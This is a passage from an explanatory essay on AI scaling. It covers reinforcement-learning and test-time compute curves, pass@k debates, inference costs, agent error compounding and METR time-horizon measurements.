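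Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a straight line of this kind for a commercial model. Success on the training tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy on held-out tasks also improves smoothly. The middle of an S-curve also looks straight, so Muse Spark may still have a ceiling, but the result suggests that the run stopped well short of it.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how the base model affects the RL curve. They trained small models on records of human chess games, then ran RL on chess puzzles. A lower pre-training loss predicted a better score after any given amount of RL, and models trained on more games also improved faster during RL. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in maths. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to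 use for RL rose with total compute, from about 20% to 28% over the range of models they fitted.

Developers must also decide how to divide rollouts among problems. Khatri and colleagues found that, for a batch of fixed size, it hardly mattered whether they used more problems or more rollouts per problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends more problems when the budget allows only a few training steps, and more rollouts per problem as the number of steps grows. One plausible reason is that mostly hard problems remain late in a run, and larger groups of rollouts are less likely to fail entirely. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains at least one success 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time.

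Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that not every RL environment has a scaling law. They trained small game-playing networks at Google DeepMind. The raw game score did not extrapolate well, so they converted it to an Elo rating, as in chess, by counting which of two agents scored higher on each of a fixed set of levels. Elo rose by 220 to 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute, which on the usual Elo scale means that the agent with ten times the compute wins about 80% of the levels. Forecasts stayed accurate for up to a hundredfold increase in compute. But in Craftax, one of their two games, the best model size fell as compute rose over part of the range, which they link to a known problem in which learning one skill holds back another.

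Dario Amodei's remark that RL scales the same way as pre-training is therefore partly right. Returns to RL compute are predictable enough to plan with, but each RL curve describes a particular set of tasks and flattens unless the developer changes something other than compute.

### How big the runs are, and whether they can keep growing

DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of its R1 model. Khatri and colleagues put that at 3.75% of pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that RL was by then using about as much compute as pre-training. AI companies rarely publish the ratio of RL to pre-training compute, and later announcements tend to give only the direction of change.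 In August 2026, for example, Meta described its Muse Spark 1.2 as the product of "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" (quoted by Simon Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

If RL compute has caught up with pre-training compute, scaling it further will be expensive. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes the best-known argument that this will slow progress. In Ord's reading of OpenAI's launch charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL takes a 10,000-fold increase. The training curve of o3 is consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold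 increase in RL compute. Comparisons between models are also consistent, since o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens.

Ord then compares RL with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates equate that with a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute, which Ord equates with a millionfold increase in RL compute. RL gains so far have added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. If RL rises from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, the total grows by only about a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and further increases multiply the total by nearly as much as they multiply RL. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before further RL scaling required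 large increases in total training compute.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord's calculation takes its slopes from a handful of points on a company's launch charts, and that better methods change the slope. On comparable tests, performance rises more than twice as steeply with Khatri and colleagues' recipe as with GRPO, the older standard algorithm. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of the training cost. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra test-time compute is often better value than more RL on tasks a model can already solve with more thinking. But RL also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before.

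A commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of Ord's essay, pursues that last point with the example of Grok 4, which had perhaps 10,000 times more RL than its earliest post-trained version. By Ord's exchange rate, that early version should match Grok 4 if given 100 times more test-time compute. The commenter doubts that it would. Ord replies that RL does make longer reasoning useful, but that users then have to pay for it. They disagree mainly about whether customers will pay much more for each query.

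Another commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, pointed out that the explanation doesn't account for a shallower slope. If each token in RL carries 10,000 times less information than in pre-training, that constant factor shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. For the slope to be shallower, RL must become less efficient as it proceeds. Ord replied that longer rollouts could cause this. As DeepSeek trained R1, its rollouts lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from 500 tokens to about 9,000. Compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute gives only 10 times the steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of steps, the slope against compute is halved. Part of the inefficiency would then be avoidable, since developers can control rollout length. Meta's training of Muse Spark already penalises long thinking. Jacob still thinks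 that RL scales worse than pre-training, but by much less than Ord estimated.

So far the slowdown has not appeared in the overall scores. The best ECI score rose by eight points between November 2025 and June 2026, in line with the earlier trend. This does not cleanly test Ord's claim, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models improved unusually fast in the same period.

### The break in 2024

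Progress sped up clearly around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI calculates that the top ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two most recent years of its data as in the two years before, with a 90% acceleration around April 2024. The best score rose by only six points in the 14 months after GPT-4's release, to 132 in May 2024, then reached 142 by December, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. Growth in METR's time horizon also accelerated, by 40% around October 2024.

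April is five months before the first reasoning model. The date comes from a trend fitted to scattered releases, so it could easily be off by a few months. There was also a sudden jump in level, which can make a fitted line appear to bend earlier than it should. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later models. On the ECI, the time horizon and a combined index of maths tests, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

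The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model unusual machine-learning problems, five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not done much RL on working under such limits, which may explain the result. A modest change could also have gone undetected, because only about a year of data came from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did speed up focus heavily on maths and programming, where automatic grading makes RL easiest.

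Epoch AI does not credit RL alone with the acceleration. Within a few months, developers began to use much more RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and each answer began to use far more compute, so a trend across models cannot separate the effects of these changes. Ord separates them a little by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from the same base. With the same number of tokens, the newer model was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times longer. Even this comparison does not fully separate the causes, because RL had made the longer reasoning productive.

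### New abilities, or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that RL-trained models solve more problems than their base models when k is small, but that the base models catch up with or overtake them when k is large. They concluded that RL mainly favours lines of reasoning that the base model already has, and loses some others. Soon afterwards, Mingjie Liu and colleagues on NVIDIA's ProRL project reported that RL had produced solutions that the base model had not found. They had trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual at the time.

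The same training run can produce both results. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and compared it with its base model at up to 1,024 attempts. On most maths tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue's team had found. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a competitive programming test.

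They attribute the difference to how RL reweights strategies. At large k, the score depends on problems that the model almost never solves. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. That chance rises to nearly 100% if RL makes the right strategy ten times more likely, and falls to about 10% if RL makes it ten times less likely. Pass@1024 can therefore change a lot in either direction without the model gaining or losing any strategy.

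The same team also looked for new strategies directly, comparing 16 answers from each model for each of 240 questions. After RL, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. But 13% of the RL model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. This is weak evidence that the approaches were new, because an approach the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples.

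RL's effects are easier to see in chess, because researchers can estimate how likely a model is to play each legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already favoured. With both effects present, pass@1 improved steadily while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models. Meta reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@16 for Muse Spark and takes this as a sign that RL has not reduced the variety of its reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that, because the losses Yue's team reported appear at much larger k.

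For a frontier model, the distinction between new abilities and amplified ones may matter less than the argument implies. If a base model would find a proof once in a million attempts, it has the ability in a mathematical sense, but that ability is useless in practice. On long tasks, better odds on each step amount to a new ability on the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 100 steps about once in 40,000 attempts, whereas at 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time. The pass@k results matter more for the limits of RL. If RL mostly amplifies rare successes, it depends on pre-training to make them possible.

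### Environments

RL also depends on its environments. In maths, an environment can be as simple as a problem, its known answer and a program that compares answers. For code, the grader usually runs a set of tests. An agent's environment takes more work to build. It needs a codebase or a copy of a business application that the system can reset before every rollout, tools for using it, and a grader that checks the final state and is hard to cheat. An environment also has to be the right difficulty for the model. Environments become less useful as the model improves, because it learns nothing from a task it always solves.

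Developers spend heavily on RL environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. A rough calculation shows why such spending can make sense. At a typical list price of $10 per million tokens, 16 rollouts of a million tokens each cost $160 every time the model trains on a task, though running one's own model costs less. If an engineer can build the task for $1,000, the compute costs as much as the task after six or seven passes. For this reason, Jacob expects spending on data to catch up with spending on compute. Jacob also expects RL's returns to improve as models stop overfitting to a small set of tasks.

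How many environments a developer needs depends on how far RL's gains carry over to other tasks. Ord suspects they carry over less than those of pre-training. Internet text taught models about many subjects that nobody had chosen, while RL improves the skills a developer decides to train. The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that maths training always improved maths, but that its effects on other tasks were hard to predict. When their Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google were trained on the same problems, one often improved on other tasks where the other got worse. Meta's smooth gains on held-out tasks are more encouraging, though those tasks may still closely resemble the training tasks.

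Developers seem to train on a wide range of tasks rather than rely on skills carrying over from a narrow set. In the Muse Spark 1.2 announcement that Willison quotes, Meta said it paired the extra compute with a wider variety of training environments. It also said it trained the model together with Muse Code, its coding agent, so that the model trained with the tools it would use once deployed.

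## Test-time compute: longer reasoning and more attempts

Developers and users can also get better results without changing a model's weights by having it do more work on each problem. In sequential scaling, the model writes one longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and some procedure picks one.

Suppose the budget is 50,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second. One long chain takes more than eight minutes. Ten attempts of 5,000 tokens, run in parallel, take 50 seconds and need roughly the same compute. Separate attempts can't build on each other's work, while a long chain can use and correct all its earlier steps. But an early mistake can spoil the whole chain, and a fresh attempt may avoid it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured this trade-off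 with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems. Longer chains needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but parallel attempts with a vote on the answer could reach it 1.6 times faster.

### What more attempts can gain

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

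pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 87%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so putting a benchmark's average success rate into it gives the wrong answer. If the model solves half the problems 4% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 2%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it solves only 49% of them.

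*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the classic study of repeated attempts, with up to 10,000 per problem in maths and programming. Its best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from real software projects. An open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

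If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance, 27 attempts would have fixed 99% of them. The real curve rises much more slowly because the bugs differ in difficulty. The first few attempts deal with the easy ones, and later attempts go to problems with smaller and smaller p. Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula usually describes the result:

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b), where a and b are negative constants fitted to the data

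Fitting a curve of this form to the two SWE-bench results gives 16% for one attempt, 32% for 10, 50% for 100 and 65% for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 15 to 18 points, so the curve looks like a straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic scale. The curve predicts 27% for five attempts, compared with the measured 30%.

### Choosing the right attempt

A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Brown and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With a perfect checker, the model's score rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. They also tried three ways to choose an answer without knowing the correct one: a majority vote, a learned judge and a vote weighted by the judge's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

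A majority vote picks the most common final answer, so it helps when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. But if the right answer appears in 2% of attempts and one wrong answer in 10%, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Voting stops improving after about 100 attempts because the rare correct answers that raise pass@k are outvoted.

A learned judge is a model trained to score answers. It can in principle pick out a rare success, but a small error rate matters more as successes get rarer. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are right, about two thirds of the answers it accepts are right. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, that figure drops to 9%. Selecting the top-scoring attempt also favours answers that the judge happens to score too highly. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute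 Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had this problem with a judge trained on a public set of human ratings. Selecting the answer it scored highest was enough to exploit its errors, probably because the ratings covered a different model's work.

Mathematics has nearly perfect checkers, such as Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In a set of programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct. The 56% result also relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempt. A programmer with a new bug seldom has tests that already check for the right fix, so 56% is closer to an upper limit than to what that programmer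 would get.

### From sampling to reasoning models

Snell and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of test-time compute. They sorted 500 MATH questions into five difficulty levels by how often Google's PaLM 2 model solved them, then looked for the best method at each level. On easy questions, repeatedly revising one answer was usually better, since the model's first try was already close. Harder questions tended to need several different approaches, so separate attempts or a search guided by a judge model worked better. Matching the method to the difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many samples, with about a quarter of the compute.

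That saving leaves out the compute used to find out how hard each question is, which took 2,048 attempts per question. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little with any method. The model also needed special training before it could revise its answers usefully, because prompting alone did not work.

OpenAI's o1 removed that last obstacle, since RL had taught it to reason at length and correct itself. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay by Toby Ord, explains why the steady rise on o1's launch chart for test-time compute is weaker evidence of a new law than it seemed. Repeated sampling also gives a nearly straight line over much of its range, as in the SWE-bench example, so the line's shape cannot show that o1's reasoning was better than brute force. Ord guesses that it was better, because otherwise it would hardly have taken so long to develop.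 The chart also doesn't show that brute force still needs a checker to choose among its answers, whereas a long chain of reasoning ends in one.

### The curves in 2026

For current models, some of the clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives the score and total cost at several reasoning-effort settings. ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, a "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses it when it gets too long.

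| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so some of these launch-day figures may have changed. On the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points and cut the bill by almost half. The model thought longer about each move but needed fewer moves. Because each move requires another call to the model, it used less compute in total, which is the opposite of the o1 chart.

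Keeping the model's reasoning between moves mattered even more than the effort setting. At medium effort, it raised the score from 38.6% to 98.4% and cut the cost by 60%. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to repeat the same deductions, which accounts for part of its apparent need for more compute.

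With the adapter, more effort can gain almost nothing, and the differences between the four scores are too small to mean much. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with an adapter. A curve that flattens at the top of a benchmark shows the limit of the test, but curves often flatten at lower scores too. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes flattening as the typical result when one model gets more time to think.

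Mathematical proof should be especially well suited to test-time compute. With a checker like Lean, a mathematician can safely discard any number of failed attempts, and if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number needed is 1/p. If a model finds a certain proof once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt costs $40, the expected bill is $400,000, which is very little for a famous conjecture. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about covering a network with loops so that each link lies on exactly two of them. OpenAI mentions the proof in its July post but doesn't say how much compute it took. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the proof came from one good run or from thousands, or plot mathematical results against compute.

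### When more thinking hurts

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to provoke this. In the simplest, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the distraction was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In its reasoning, the model tried to use everything in the prompt, and it often considered the simple answer before returning to the distraction.

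DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distractions. In that set-up, the team left the length of reasoning open, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is confused. When the team set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's steep drop did not appear. Opus 4 got worse in both set-ups, so it is better evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

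Longer reasoning caused different errors in other tasks and models. OpenAI's o3 handled most distractions well but tended to overcomplicate trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes. When models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to give weight to plausible but irrelevant facts, and a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found no decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, so their results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not that it commonly does.

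The later paper *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) suggests that training can remove inverse scaling in models that answer questions about sound recordings. Without reasoning training, accuracy collapsed as the reasoning got longer, and with standard RL it fluctuated without a clear benefit. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, at just 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Frontier models produce much longer reasoning, so the result may not carry over. It fits the view that inverse scaling comes from how developers train models to reason and isn't an unavoidable effect of longer reasoning.

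### Did inference spending buy the recent progress?

Recent progress may be less impressive than it looks if better answers came mainly from longer reasoning, because users pay for that reasoning every time. In October 2025, Ord made this case in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7, as mentioned in the previous section. On the hardest MATH problems, the newer model gained 6 percentage points at equal length and another 28 from reasoning up to 30 times longer. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 82% of the gain on those problems, compared with 63% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and 92% on a mock version of the AIME.

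Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to each cause, after comparing the older model to the newer one with thinking turned off. Even with thinking off, the newer model wrote about twice as many tokens as the older one, a difference that Ord's method corrects for. But Ord's estimate is based on a single pair of models, and it attributes to length some gains that RL made possible.

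Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to a different step in the argument, the one from rising bills to unsustainable progress. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, points out that costs can rise for two reasons. Models may spend more on the same job, or they may take on bigger jobs. The useful figure is the cost ratio:

cost ratio = what the AI spends on a task / what a person would cost for the same task

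Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $3, and a person would charge $100. A year later, a new model does an eight-hour job for $24, and a person would charge $800. The bill is eight times higher, but the model still costs 3% as much as the person. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that raise this ratio, since only those gains reduce the model's cost advantage over human labour. It suspects that most of the progress in 2025 did not raise the ratio, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in its post use invented data to illustrate the idea.

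In December 2025, Ord examined real costs and found signs that the best agents were getting more expensive per hour of human work replaced. Near the limit of its ability, o3 cost about $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer, though o3's price was an estimate. A follow-up analysis on Redwood Research's blog used METR's records of individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. For successful tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, the typical cost was around 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend across successive frontier models. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

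The two results differ mostly because they calculate different ratios. Ord took the spending limit per task that a model needed to reach its best time horizon and divided it by that horizon. But the limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model completes, which take much more work than a typical task. GPT-5 needed a limit of over $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, while its successes on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

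Redwood's figure is biased in the other direction, toward understating the model's cost, because it leaves out failed attempts and the tasks a model completes may be the cheap ones. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, a success would still cost only about 6% of the human cost. Including the failures raised the ratio of model cost to human cost for early reasoning models such as o1 and o3 but made little difference for most others.

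Ord and Redwood can both be right, because the cost ratio in dollars can stay flat while token use rises steeply if each token gets cheaper or does more. Ord's comparison explains how one model beat its predecessor. Redwood's ratio shows whether the progress is affordable, and the evidence so far suggests it is.

### The falling price of a given score

Ord's worry also depends on how long a high price lasts. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only threefold. Models had learned to reason more concisely, smaller models had learned from the reasoning of larger ones, and chips and serving software had improved.

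Roodman and Bye (2026) give a broader estimate for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell faster in maths (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

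Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, and two years later they fall by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In a recent, even faster drop, GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra on a combined index in November at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol's list price per token is a fifth of Astra's, so it probably also used fewer tokens per task.

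At these rates, falling prices can make up for the extra compute that the logarithmic curves require. If a better answer takes 100 times the compute of an ordinary one and the price falls 13-fold a year, then in about 1.8 years the better answer will cost what the ordinary one costs today. If the price falls fivefold a year, this will take nearly three years. Users at the frontier may never notice the saving, because they keep moving to harder tasks. The rate is also uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

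Benchmark prices probably overstate the fall in the cost of real work. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on the output of larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that companies may also be selling below cost. Another pointed out that open-ended work involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected their price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Attempts are getting cheaper very quickly, but someone still has to identify the right one when no automatic checker exists.

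## Agents: longer tasks, tools and many copies at once

An agent can check some of its own work, because it can act and then look at the result. Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accent. A reasoning model that sees only the bug report can think for an hour about likely causes, but it can't read the configuration file. An agent can open the file, change a line, run the program again and read the new error message. The file and the error message give it information that was in neither the prompt nor the weights.

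The agent also needs memory that lasts between steps. The simplest form is a transcript of its commands and their results, which the model receives as input at every step. When the transcript gets too long, the surrounding software condenses it, or the model keeps notes in a file. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with and without its earlier reasoning show how much memory matters.

### Compounding errors, and why agents survive them

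If a task takes n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 90% of the time. The longest task an agent can complete at least half the time has about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. In this model, halving the error rate per step about doubles that length.

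But the formula treats every mistake as fatal, and many do no lasting harm, such as a mistyped command that the agent corrects on the next line. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of fatal errors per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten therefore completes 100 steps 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes errors on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. The repairs add only a few steps.

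An agent can recover from a mistake only if it can notice and undo it. A failed test is easy to notice and usually easy to fix. But an agent gets no error message when it misunderstands what the user wanted, and it can't restore a database after deleting the only copy.

The assumption that errors are independent also fits the data badly. METR runs an agent six times on each task. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success therefore depends much more on the task than on luck, and running the agent again can help only with the mixed third.

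### The time-horizon trend

METR fits each agent's results with a logistic curve, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the time the task takes a skilled person
- h is the 50% time horizon
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer

With β = 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Rein, a METR researcher, gives examples of the tasks. One of the shortest, picking the file most likely to contain a password, takes a person a few seconds, and even GPT-2 could do it. Writing a 20-line script that processes a table takes a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal representation of words someone has scrambled takes about eight hours.

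To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. These professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent parts. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

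In METR's original paper, Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old error margins. The horizon had clearly grown faster since 2024, doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold a year.

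METR's latest figures were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth a year. GPT-5, released 13 months before Astra, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the horizon has doubled about four times since, although METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

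### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its 50% point ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with that set of tasks.

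The November update adds much longer tasks, but these are expensive to calibrate. At $150 an hour, having three people attempt a 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and a hundred such tasks would cost $1.8 million. METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people, which adds uncertainty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analyses the older data to test how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

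A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the relationship between difficulty and human time from 228 tasks and 26 models, instead of assuming its form. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A modest improvement could therefore make the horizon of a model in that range ten times longer. By Rein's rough dating, the best models passed 30 minutes in 2024, so this flat range can't explain the fast growth since then.

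The software around the model is another source of doubt. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the practical improvement in coding agents during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the programs in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models work, and that METR's tests left these out. This objection has become weaker, because METR's *Notes* include a February 2026 measurement of time horizons with both programs, and METR now considers them when it chooses the software for a test.

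### Clean tasks and real work

METR's update also tested models on tasks that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

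Other workplace evidence is similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. METR found in March 2026 (*Notes*) that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written code changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's automatic tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the gap between benchmarks and real work is more than a hundredfold. Extrapolating from the ECI, Naam estimates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's reported figure for research work inside the company and 177 times Google's figure, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations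 predicted.

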